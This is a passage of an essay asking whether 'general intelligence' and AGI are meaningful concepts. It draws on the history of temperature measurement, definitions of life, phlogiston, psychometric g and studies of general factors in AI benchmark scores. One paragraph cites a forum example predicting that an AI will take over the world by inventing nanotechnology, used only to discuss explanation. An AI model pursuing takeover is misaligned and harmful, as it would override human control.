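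The paper's more careful claim is that evidence about what AI systems can do may not settle the dispute by itself. This seems right, because we can't learn from test scores how much to value efficient learning compared with useful work. But the same is true of cars. Two people can accept all the crash tests and fuel figures and still disagree about which car is best, because one has four children and the other has a long commute.

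## How have sciences worked without agreed definitions?

While people are still arguing about a concept, it can be hard to tell whether it is immature or empty. Both kinds attract rival definitions, tests that give different answers, and critics who want to drop the word. Temperature and phlogiston were both once in this state, but temperature became central to physics and chemists gave up phlogiston. Their histories suggest how to tell the two kinds of concept apart.

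### Thermometers before temperature

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, wrote a 2004 book on the history of temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that he could not find out what the degrees on thermometers meant because each workman used his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

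The obvious remedy was to mark two points that everyone could reproduce, such as the melting of ice and the boiling of water, and divide the space between them into 100 equal degrees. But the boiling point was hard to fix. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Scientists found that steam at a standard pressure gave a steadier reading than the water did.

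A harder problem arose between the two points. Thermometers containing different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 because their makers had set them to, but not in the middle:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best liquid for a thermometer would expand by the same amount for every degree. But checking whether mercury does this requires warming it in equal steps of temperature, and only an already trusted thermometer can show that the steps are equal.

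De Luc tried to escape this circle by mixing water. On the scale he used, water boiled at 80 degrees, so equal amounts of freezing and boiling water ought to produce a mixture at 40. At that point a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and one filled with water only 19.2, so mercury seemed the best choice. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. The chemist John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Nobody could decide who was right without a thermometer already known to be reliable.

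In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, because a thing can have only one temperature at a time, whatever temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers holding air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

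This gave Regnault a good reason to reject mercury thermometers at high temperatures, without any theory of what temperature is. It didn't prove that air thermometers were right, because instruments can agree perfectly and still be wrong, like clocks that all lose ten minutes a day. A thermometer containing a different gas differed from Regnault's air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320.

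William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supplied the theory. An ideal heat engine takes in heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and releases the rest to a cold body. In 1854 Kelvin defined the ratio of the two bodies' temperatures as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat released:

T₁ ÷ T₂ = Q₁ ÷ Q₂

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and releases 300, the hot body's temperature is four-thirds of the cold body's, measured from absolute zero. The definition doesn't depend on mercury, air or any other substance.

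This was Kelvin's second exact definition of temperature within six years. His first, in 1848, relied on Sadi Carnot's theory that an engine releases as much heat as it takes in, and he revised it after James Joule persuaded him that engines turn heat into work. According to the NYU notes, a reading of 200 degrees on an air thermometer corresponds to about 180 on Kelvin's first scale, but to very nearly 200 on his second.

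### Building on a rough standard

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so physicists still had to connect Kelvin's definition with real thermometers. Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier found a way in 1887. They assumed that the air thermometer was roughly right and used its readings to estimate how far real air departs from an ideal gas. Then they corrected the thermometer by that estimate. Physicists can repeat the procedure with the corrected thermometer, and if all goes well, the corrections get smaller each time.

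Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which people create "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one". They use a rough standard to build a better one, which then corrects the rough one. The first standard for heat was touch. People accepted early instruments because the liquid in them rose near a fire and fell in the snow, as they expected from touch. Later they trusted the instruments over touch. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. Chang also gives the example of his scratched glasses. He can't see the scratches without wearing the glasses, so he puts them on and looks in a mirror.

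In *Iterative Explication*, the philosopher Catherine Elgin applies the idea to concepts as well as instruments. She argues that each improvement in a concept prepares for the next, so nobody has to find the right definition at the start.

Iteration can fail, though. Mathematicians use a similar procedure, Newton's method, to solve equations by improving a first guess, but if that guess is bad, the answers may never converge. Starting with an exact definition doesn't guarantee success either. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes Carnap's observation that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, looked for laws connecting it with other quantities, found none, and discarded it as "not fruitful". Temperature, by contrast, appears in many important laws.

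A successful refinement may also leave out something people cared about. *AI ethics in computational psychiatry* suggests that as psychiatrists replace patients' reports with objective measures, they may neglect parts of the patients' conscious experience. Similarly, a thermometer doesn't measure how much colder the wind makes a person feel.

### Life and water

Biologists have done very well without an agreed definition of life. In *Defining 'Life'* (2002), the philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba point out that definitions based on metabolism have trouble excluding fire, and those based on thermodynamics have trouble excluding crystals. A popular alternative defines life as a self-sustaining chemical system "capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". But this would exclude mules, which are plainly alive but can't evolve in this way because they are sterile.

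Cleland and Chyba think better wording would not settle the debate over how to define life. A definition analyses a concept we already have. This works for "bachelor", because there is nothing more to being a bachelor than what we mean by the word, but it doesn't work for "water". Before chemists knew about molecules, the best anyone could do was to list properties such as being "wet, odorless, tasteless, and thirst quenching". Some other liquid might have had all of these, and people could have argued forever about which were essential. Chemists ended the argument when, after developing a theory of molecules, they discovered that water is H₂O, which is true of ice and steam too. Similarly, Cleland and Chyba think people will go on arguing about the definition of life until biologists have a general theory of living things.

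The comparison between life and water, which draws heavily on Putnam's account of reference, may be wrong. Cleland and Chyba accept that life may not be a natural kind, a category whose members nature determines. If it isn't, life has no hidden nature to discover, and the definition of "life" will always be a matter of choice.

Jan Spacek argued that if astrobiologists can't define "life", they should get rid of the term, a proposal much like Togelius's advice about AGI. Cleland (2022), in *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’*, replied that a term can be useful in science without a definition. For example, many astrobiologists believe that life needs liquid water, and they use this belief to choose which planets and moons to study.

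But researchers need working criteria. An engineer designing a probe to look for life on Mars can't wait for a theory of living systems, because someone has to choose the instruments. Cleland and Chyba grant this, and their example shows how much can depend on the choice. In 1976 NASA's two Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of microbes. The head of the biology team later wrote that one experiment's results, taken alone, would almost certainly have counted as evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules. Its designers hadn't meant it as a test for life, but many scientists treated it as one and concluded that there was no life where the probes landed. Later work suggested that the instrument could have missed about a million bacterial cells in each gram of soil.

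The mission therefore needed criteria, but not a definition of life. "No organic molecules, no life" was a reasonable rule of thumb, just as the mercury thermometer was a reasonable instrument. But Regnault could find the thermometer's fault by comparing dozens of readings in his laboratory, while by 2002 nobody had sent another mission dedicated to looking for life on the surface of Mars or anywhere else.

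### Concepts that failed

In the eighteenth century many chemists believed that things burn by giving off phlogiston. The theory explained why charcoal leaves little ash (it was supposedly nearly all phlogiston) and why a candle goes out under a jar (the air couldn't absorb any more). But metals get heavier when they burn, and they should get lighter if they are losing something. Some defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Antoine Lavoisier's better explanation was that burning things combine with oxygen from the air.

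The belief that living bodies depend on a special "vital force", absent from lifeless matter, declined more slowly. Nobody found a way to measure this force, and chemists gradually explained more of what it was supposed to do. In 1828, for instance, Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without using a kidney.

Caloric, the supposed substance of heat, is the closest comparison with temperature and comes from the same science. William Irvine had a clear idea of how it worked. He held that the heat in a body equals its heat capacity multiplied by its temperature above absolute zero. On his account, melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer because its heat capacity increases. Dividing the heat absorbed by the increase in capacity should therefore give the number of degrees between absolute zero and the melting point.

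The estimates of absolute zero varied widely, and all were far below the modern value of −273.15°C. Irvine put it at −900°F, Dalton's figures ran from −4,000°F to −11,000°F, and Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace got anything from −600°C to −14,000°C. Claude Pouillet had more success measuring the freezing point of mercury. He used an air thermometer, an electrical device made of two metals, and alcohol thermometers. None of these had a secure foundation at such low temperatures, but they all gave about −40°C. The instruments work in different ways and would tend to go wrong in different ways, so their agreement is hard to explain as luck.

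Failed concepts can also lead to correct results. Laplace used caloric to argue, correctly, that gas thermometers were the most accurate kind. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley heated a compound of lead in hydrogen, which he believed to be phlogiston, and obtained metallic lead, as he had expected from his theory.

### Is general intelligence like phlogiston?

In October 2025, around the time of the Royal Society's meeting on Turing, Vallor wrote on Bluesky that general intelligence is "an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real". Vallor compared it to phlogiston and the aether, as in the later seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, and added that a richer scientific account would better explain whatever the concept is used to explain.

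Ball reports that Vallor called AGI meaningless at the meeting, but the comparison with phlogiston implies instead that general intelligence does not exist. Chemists could find out that phlogiston did not exist because the word had a meaning. They had a real debate about it, and one side was wrong. If general intelligence is like phlogiston, then people who say that a machine has it are wrong, and the sceptics who deny it are right. The comparison therefore counts against the claim that debates about AGI are empty.

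Vallor would still talk about intelligence, but would ask which "cluster of intelligent capabilities" people and the planet need and don't yet have, instead of when AGI will arrive. Vallor objects to the idea that intelligence is one general quality. Whether that idea should be abandoned, as phlogiston was, depends largely on the data about general ability in people and machines. Chemists had weighing experiments and a rival theory to help them reject phlogiston.

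In the 4gravitons post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, the physics blogger who quotes Vallor agrees with much of this. A computer can have more or less memory, a faster or slower processor, and better or worse data to learn from, and the blogger sees no need for a further quality called general intelligence. But the blogger thinks AGI makes sense as a product, like a word processor. No scientist believes in a general power of processing words, and companies still pay people to write, but everyone knows what a word processor is, and word processors completely changed offices. An AGI would be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks, well enough, that employers stop hiring people to do them.

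This is a good defence of the economic sense of AGI, but it doesn't help someone who means a machine with a mind as flexible as ours. It also leaves open why many intellectual tasks, as the blogger says, "seem to come bundled together". The only reason may be that employers find it convenient to give one person several jobs, in which case AGI is just a commercial category. Or the same ability may help with all of the tasks, in which case science would have something to explain that looks rather like general intelligence.

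### An explanation that explains nothing

Phlogiston also appears in *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post by a user called XiXiDu on the rationalist forum LessWrong. XiXiDu closely follows an older essay by Yudkowsky about the word "emergence", and complains that people use "intelligence" as an explanation when it explains nothing. XiXiDu suggests deleting the word to see what changes. For example, someone might predict that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. We expect exactly the same events if we delete the mention of intelligence, or replace "intelligence" with "magic".

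Molière made fun of this kind of explanation in a 1673 play, in which a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The statement is meaningful and even true, since opium does have the power to make people sleep, but it is worthless as an explanation. Likewise, the prediction about nanotechnology in XiXiDu's exercise still has plenty of content after the deletion, and we could compare the two versions only because we understood both. An argument about AGI can make a definite claim about what a machine will do without explaining how the machine would do it.

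Another user, Yvain, replied that "intelligent" can explain things in the way "fast" does. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start, and saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. XiXiDu answered, in *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, that we still can't use a concept this vague to estimate how large an AI's advantage would be, or how likely. XiXiDu compared the concept to the word "tech", which *Star Trek* writers put in a script whenever they needed to solve a plot problem, leaving consultants to fill in the details.

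Both have a point, and an example from the comments shows how. A general wins four evenly matched battles in a row and credits his own genius. One in sixteen ordinary generals would have done as well by luck. If the victories are our only evidence of his genius, we can't use it to explain them. His genius becomes a more useful explanation if he also plays chess well, did well at military academy and impresses other generals with his plans, because then, even before the first battle, we could have expected him to win. We would still need to know much more to say how many battles he will win, which is the kind of estimate XiXiDu wants.

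### Four marks of a maturing concept

These histories suggest four things to look for in a concept that people use without an agreed definition:

1. **Independent measures converge.** Methods that could go wrong in different ways give increasingly similar results, as Pouillet's did for mercury. Irvine's method gave wildly different values for absolute zero.
2. **The measures predict something new.** Someone who knows the results can foresee facts that played no part in designing the measure, and that others can check.
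3. **Errors get corrected.** Researchers use the measures they have to find faults in them and build better ones. An excuse such as negative weight doesn't count, because it protects the concept without improving any measurement.
4. **A theory begins to explain why.** It explains why the measures agree, where they should fail and by how much, as Kelvin's did for gas thermometers.

No single mark is enough. Priestley's prediction about lead succeeded even though his theory was false, and methods that share a fault can converge on a wrong result. Concepts also take time to acquire these marks. Someone who looked for them in Halley's day would have found very little to support temperature, and would have been wrong to call it empty. Their absence at an early stage shows only that a concept is unproven. It is much worse for a concept if careful people keep measuring and their results stay as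 far apart as the estimates of absolute zero.

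## Is there a general ability to measure, in people or in machines?

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists what they thought intelligence was, and published fourteen different answers. The respondents included Henmon and Woodrow, who disagreed about whether intelligence includes what a person already knows. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked about two dozen experts the same question and got about two dozen answers. Both groups often mentioned reasoning and problem solving. The later group also said a lot about how people monitor their own thinking, which hardly anyone had mentioned in 1921.

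Psychologists began testing people before they agreed on a definition of intelligence. In 1923, Boring defined intelligence as whatever the tests measure. This is an operational definition, which fixes a term by a procedure for testing or measuring it. Boring knew it was narrow and offered it as a place to start. But there are many tests, and if people who did well on one did no better than anyone else on the next, his definition would give each test its own kind of intelligence. The definition is therefore useful only if people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and psychologists could check that without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

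### The positive manifold

The British psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Schoolchildren who were good at Classics were usually better than average at French and mathematics, and even at telling musical notes apart. Later researchers found the same pattern with many other tests and in many cultures. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no such connection. The correlations are all positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

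Spearman summarized the pattern with a single statistical factor, *g*, short for "general". A person's *g* is roughly a weighted average of their scores on all the tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores. More specific abilities and chance account for the rest.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is the usual way to classify those abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues used it for their definition of AGI. It has three levels, with *g* at the top. The middle level has about sixteen broad abilities. One is fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems such as finding the next letter after A, C, E, G, and another is comprehension-knowledge, which a vocabulary test measures. Others include short-term memory and the ability to picture how a shape would look from another side. Each broad ability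 covers several narrow ones at the bottom level, such as reasoning with numbers. Two people with the same *g* can therefore be good at different things.

The factor has some of the marks of a maturing concept. When psychologists built separate batteries of tests to measure supposedly different abilities, the values of *g* from the different batteries correlated above 0.95. Scores also help to predict how far people go in education and how well they do at work, although estimates of the correlation with job performance have fallen a great deal. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated it at 0.51. Researchers adjust such estimates upward because employers tend to hire the applicants with higher scores. The workers available to study therefore have a narrower range of scores than the applicants did, which makes the correlation look too small. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued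 that earlier researchers had corrected too much, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. In a 2024 review that used only data from this century, Sackett's group estimated it at 0.22.

The difference is larger than it looks, because the share of variance a correlation accounts for is its square. At 0.51, test scores account for about 26 per cent of the variation in job performance, compared with about 10 per cent at 0.31 and about 5 per cent at 0.22. A manager who relied on *g* alone would make many mistakes. But in making the revision, researchers found and corrected a fault in their own measurements, much as Regnault did with mercury thermometers.

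### Two explanations for the same numbers

It is harder to say what *g* is. Suppose people take three tests, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Statisticians can combine the three scores into one number, called the first principal component, which captures as much of the variance as any single number can. When all the correlations are equal, its share of the variance is:

share = [1 + (n − 1) × r] ÷ n

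Here n is the number of tests and r is the correlation between each pair. For three tests that correlate at 0.5, the share is (1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 3, or 67 per cent. If the tests were uncorrelated, the share would be 33 per cent.

One explanation is that all three tests draw on a single general ability. If each score is the sum of that ability and another one peculiar to the test, and both vary equally, the correlations come out at exactly 0.5. But suppose instead that there are three unrelated abilities, which vary equally from person to person, and that each test draws on two of them:

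- Test A, mental arithmetic, draws on ability 1 (number) and ability 2 (memory).
- Test B, retelling a story, draws on ability 2 (memory) and ability 3 (language).
- Test C, word problems in mathematics, draws on ability 3 (language) and ability 1 (number).

Any two of these tests share one of their two abilities, so they correlate at 0.5, and the first component again accounts for 67 per cent of the variance. But no ability is common to all three tests, and the "general factor" is just number, memory and language added together.

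The correlations among the three tests can't show which explanation is right, but other evidence could. If the second explanation is right, training people's memory would make them better at arithmetic and at retelling stories but not at word problems. Improving a general ability would raise all three scores. Adding a test of memory alone would also help, because under the second explanation its scores would not correlate with scores on word problems.

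Psychologists therefore distinguish a statistical *g* from a causal one. Statistical *g* summarizes the correlations among people's test scores, and nobody seriously disputes that it can be found. Causal *g* would be a real capacity that makes the scores correlate. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain.

Three rival theories accept statistical *g* but explain it without causal *g*. Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, resembles the example above but has a great many small elements instead of three abilities. Each test draws on a large sample of these elements, so any two tests overlap. According to mutualism, separate abilities help each other grow. A child with a good memory picks up words faster, the words make explanations easier to follow, and in time all the abilities correlate even though they began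 separately. According to process overlap theory, many different tests require processes such as controlling one's attention. Someone weak in these processes will do worse on many tests, but they are several processes, not one general ability.

Vallor's comparison of general intelligence with phlogiston may fit causal *g*, which psychologists could one day give up in favour of one of these theories. It doesn't fit statistical *g*, because the correlations would remain and still need explaining, just as things still burned after chemists abandoned phlogiston.

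### Giving the tests to machines

Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac began with the scores of 3,862 language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies, so they narrowed the sample to 591 fairly distinct models. They used 12 tests of mathematics, reading, reasoning and knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance.

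The tests explain part of the difference between models and people. Their median length was about 300 questions, which reduces the effect of luck, and models don't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, since none covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But even on purely verbal tests, people's scores correlate at only about 0.55 to 0.60, so this similarity is probably not the whole explanation.

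A general factor describes how models differ from each other, not how capable they are. A group of very poor chatbots could produce a strong general factor, as long as those better at grammar were also better at arithmetic. An ability that every model lacks can't contribute to the factor, so if no model could remember a conversation from the week before, the correlations would not show it. Some psychologists have proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should mean the positive manifold, at any level of ability. By that definition AGI arrived some years ago, but it is not what Brockman, Walsh or anyone else was arguing about in 2026.

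Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it was intelligence. Psychologists distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is what someone has already learned to do. A test of intelligence needs unfamiliar problems, and models train on so much text that it is hard to know what is unfamiliar to them. Gignac and a co-author had argued earlier that the evidence may point more to achievement than to intelligence, and the paper with Ilić leaves the question open. The question is one of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Correlations among the 12 tests can't answer it, because students who had memorized different amounts of the same encyclopedia would also do consistently well or badly across subjects.

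### The rise and fall of a factor

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, published in April 2026, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked at how the pattern has changed over time. He collected the scores of 39 leading models on 14 benchmarks, or standard tests. Most of the possible scores were missing, because developers stop using old benchmarks and can't run new ones on models they have retired. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks, and for those models the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

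That figure is inflated, as Krakauer explains. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among ten-year-olds, the correlation nearly disappears. Similarly, models get better at most things with each generation, so a sample from 2023 to 2025 will show strong correlations even if the abilities have little to do with each other. Companies also train their models on much of the same internet text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All the correlations were still positive, so the trend does not fully explain them.

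The "fall" in the title comes from dividing the models into periods. On four of the benchmarks, the first component had these shares:

| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks models' abilities rose together in 2023 because every company was making its models bigger in much the same way. Companies then began to specialize, and in late 2024 they introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models did especially well on hard mathematics and science tests, which would weaken the correlations between those tests and others.

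This explanation is plausible, but the last row can't support it because it covers only four models. Krakauer tested some of the other results by shuffling the scores at random, which destroys any real connection between the benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the shuffled scores gave a first component of 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty. With four models that would happen more often, so the 64 per cent figure is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. Krakauer acknowledges that there are too few data for this period to confirm a second factor. The fall from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods, on five benchmarks, is somewhat better evidence, but each figure comes from seven models.

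Krakauer also finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative once the general factor is removed, and takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But much of this result follows from the arithmetic of removing a general factor. Suppose a teacher takes each pupil's marks in five subjects and subtracts that pupil's own average. The remainders add up to zero, so a pupil who is above their own average in one subject must be below it in another, whether or not studying one subject harms the rest. With five equally variable subjects, the remaining correlations must average −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pattern within the correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics still goes with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems go with writing code, which suggests some narrower abilities below the general one.

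### Larger samples

Other studies from 2026 used larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in their scores. The paper treats this result as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic abilities.

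Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. It had scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks that involve using software tools. The first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in scores. By a slightly different measure, adjusting for release date lowered the general factor's share from about 75 to 60 per cent, but the size of that drop is so uncertain that the data are compatible with no drop at all. The adjustment can also remove too much, because newer models are better partly through real progress.

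Zhu then hid the scores on each economic benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. The simple average of the eleven accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors raised this to about 81 per cent with the statistical methods that fitted best, although the single average did better with some other methods. So one number captures most of what distinguishes these models, but probably not all of it.

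This makes the disagreement over definitions of AGI matter a little less. Matching an educated adult (AGI₁) and outperforming people at paid work (AGI₂) are different standards, but in Zhu's data the economic benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. People who hold the two definitions will therefore often agree on which of two models is closer to AGI, even if they disagree on whether either qualifies. But benchmarks may not measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only about half came with any evidence of construct validity.

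Researchers also disagree on how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found three, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Another study, which Zhu reviews, found eight. The number depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count, and partly on which models are tested. *BenchScope* (2026) points out that the number of dimensions in a test can change with the models taking it, so researchers should recalculate it as new models appear. The same is true of people, since a test of long division would reveal large differences in a class of nine-year-olds but hardly any among accountants.

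### One ability or a large budget?

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines the general factor in machines using a varied set of benchmarks, including some that test vision and some in which models operate a computer. The first component explained about half of the variance, close to the human figure. A second was barely distinguishable from noise, but the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. They were good at carrying out tasks on their own and less good at vision and advanced mathematics.

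The post describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and companies work on each one because their customers want them all. Scores would rise together in both worlds. The distinction is the same as that between causal and statistical *g*, except that in the contingent world the scores rise together because developers fund work on every ability.

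The odd second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on models that write software and carry out tasks, and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. On the other side, early language models trained only to predict the next word beat specialized programs at many tasks they hadn't been trained for.

With machines, researchers can also run experiments that would be impossible with people. Ilić and Gignac describe one in which Google trained versions of a model at four sizes and gave them 27 tests. The larger versions did better, though not by the same amount on every test. Size is therefore a common cause of many abilities, but this doesn't show that a single general ability underlies them. Better food, for example, makes children both taller and stronger, but height and strength are different traits.

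Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found signs of both a general ability and separate skills in more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. A general factor combined with a smaller factor for each benchmark best explained the answers. The general factor rose steadily with the size of the model. After accounting for the general factor, skill at following exact instructions depended on how developers had trained the model, not on its size. Some kinds of training that improved this skill were associated with worse results on puzzles that require reasoning about a story.

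Hardy and colleagues' results also suggest caution about single scores, because a general factor can separate strong models from weak ones without showing which of two strong models is better. When they ranked the models by the general factor instead of by the leaderboard's average, about 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent.

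### Strange intelligence

All these studies compare models with other models, while arguments about AGI usually compare models with people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale can compare models with people. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make. Any single score for both would depend on the weight given to each kind of task, as Hendrycks and colleagues' totals do.

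They draw two practical conclusions. One is that a single bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Researchers can make an image-recognition program label a photograph as something else entirely by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Later experiments suggested that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. If Walsh's eight-year-old does beat Astra at something trivial, that would count against the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but it wouldn't show that Astra's intelligence is narrow.

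The other conclusion is that a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has broad ability. We can learn something about a stranger's reasoning from a vocabulary test because the two correlate among people, but that correlation may not hold for a machine. A person with full marks in mathematics can almost certainly remember the gist of a story until the next day, but GPT-5, with the same marks, scored zero for storing long-term memories.

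Chilson and Schwitzgebel weaken their case by relying on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several largely separate intelligences. They refer to "poor correlations" among human intellectual skills, which is hard to reconcile with a century of results in which the correlations average nearly 0.5. Their point about weights also depends on the correlations. If two tests ranked everyone in the same order, it wouldn't matter how much each one counted. If 12 tests all correlate with each other at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, the total score on any six will correlate at about 0.96 with the total on the other six. Most sensible weights will therefore rank current models in much the same order on tests like these.

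But their argument holds for comparisons between models and people. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and can do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Which of them scores higher overall therefore depends on how much weight each test gets. Finding a strong general factor among people and another among models doesn't solve this problem, because the two factors can be made up of different abilities. Similarly, ranking cars by performance and boats by performance doesn't tell us whether a good car is better than a good boat.

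### How mature is the measurement of machines?

Among models, independent measures agree to some extent. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single score. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with an index built from a different set of benchmarks, and the two correlated at 0.95 across 118 model versions. This agreement is less impressive than that among Pouillet's three instruments, because two sets of public benchmarks probably share some faults, such as developers training their models with the benchmarks in mind.

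New kinds of test are better evidence. Epoch AI suggested finding a test of something unusual that models can't have seen in training, and checking whether the general factor still predicts the results. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests how well models forecast events in simulated worlds, is fairly close to such a test. Its overall scores correlated with the Epoch index at 0.86, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.69. Some of that correlation may again come from comparing older models with newer ones. Even so, the index is a good predictor of how models do on a task it wasn't built to measure.

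Researchers are also finding errors and correcting them by removing near-copies from their samples and adjusting for release dates. The most serious remaining gap is in what the benchmarks cover. Analyzing existing scores cannot reveal an ability that nobody has tested, so progress depends on new tests of abilities such as memory over weeks.

Researchers lack a theory like Kelvin's that would explain why benchmarks agree and where each will go wrong. They know that bigger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, but they can't say in advance which unfamiliar tasks the next model will do well, or whether its success will come from one ability or a hundred.

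## Does the study of cognition rest on a definition of cognition?

The second premise of the emptiness charge concerns cognition as well as intelligence, since people often explain AGI in terms of cognitive skills. Cognitive scientists have never agreed on what cognition is, though they might seem the right people to say which skills are cognitive. *Rethinking the problem of cognition* (Akagi 2017) describes this lack of agreement and a widespread feeling that someone ought to resolve it. If a debate needs settled terms to have content, the emptiness charge applies to cognitive science as much as to the debate about AGI.

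### Otto's notebook

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga and is therefore part of his mind. The philosopher John Searle strongly rejected this theory.

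Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa gave a more useful reply in 2001. They argued that a notebook can help Otto think without being part of his thinking. To separate the two, they proposed a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that distinguishes cognitive processes from everything else. Their mark has two parts:

- **Non-derived content.** The ink in Otto's notebook refers to a street only because people have agreed on what the letters and numerals mean. Adams and Aizawa hold that a thought about the street needs no such agreement, and that cognition must involve representations of this kind.
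- **The right kind of processing.** People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and they group items into chunks. A notebook shows neither pattern, so whatever it does is not what psychologists study as memory.

Clark answered with a story about Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, so they can read the pages later. The words in these pictures would have only conventional meaning, but we would surely count the pictures as part of the Martians' memory. The demand for human patterns of recall has a similar weakness, because a Martian who remembered the middle of a list perfectly would still have a memory.

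Philosophers have continued to propose other marks of the cognitive. Mark Rowlands requires, among other things, that a cognitive process belong to a subject, but this condition is hardly clearer than the term "cognitive" itself. Gough describes two recent proposals based on free energy, a quantity from a mathematical theory of how living things maintain themselves, and notes that several philosophers have begun to ask what purpose the search for a mark serves.

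### Can a bacterium remember?

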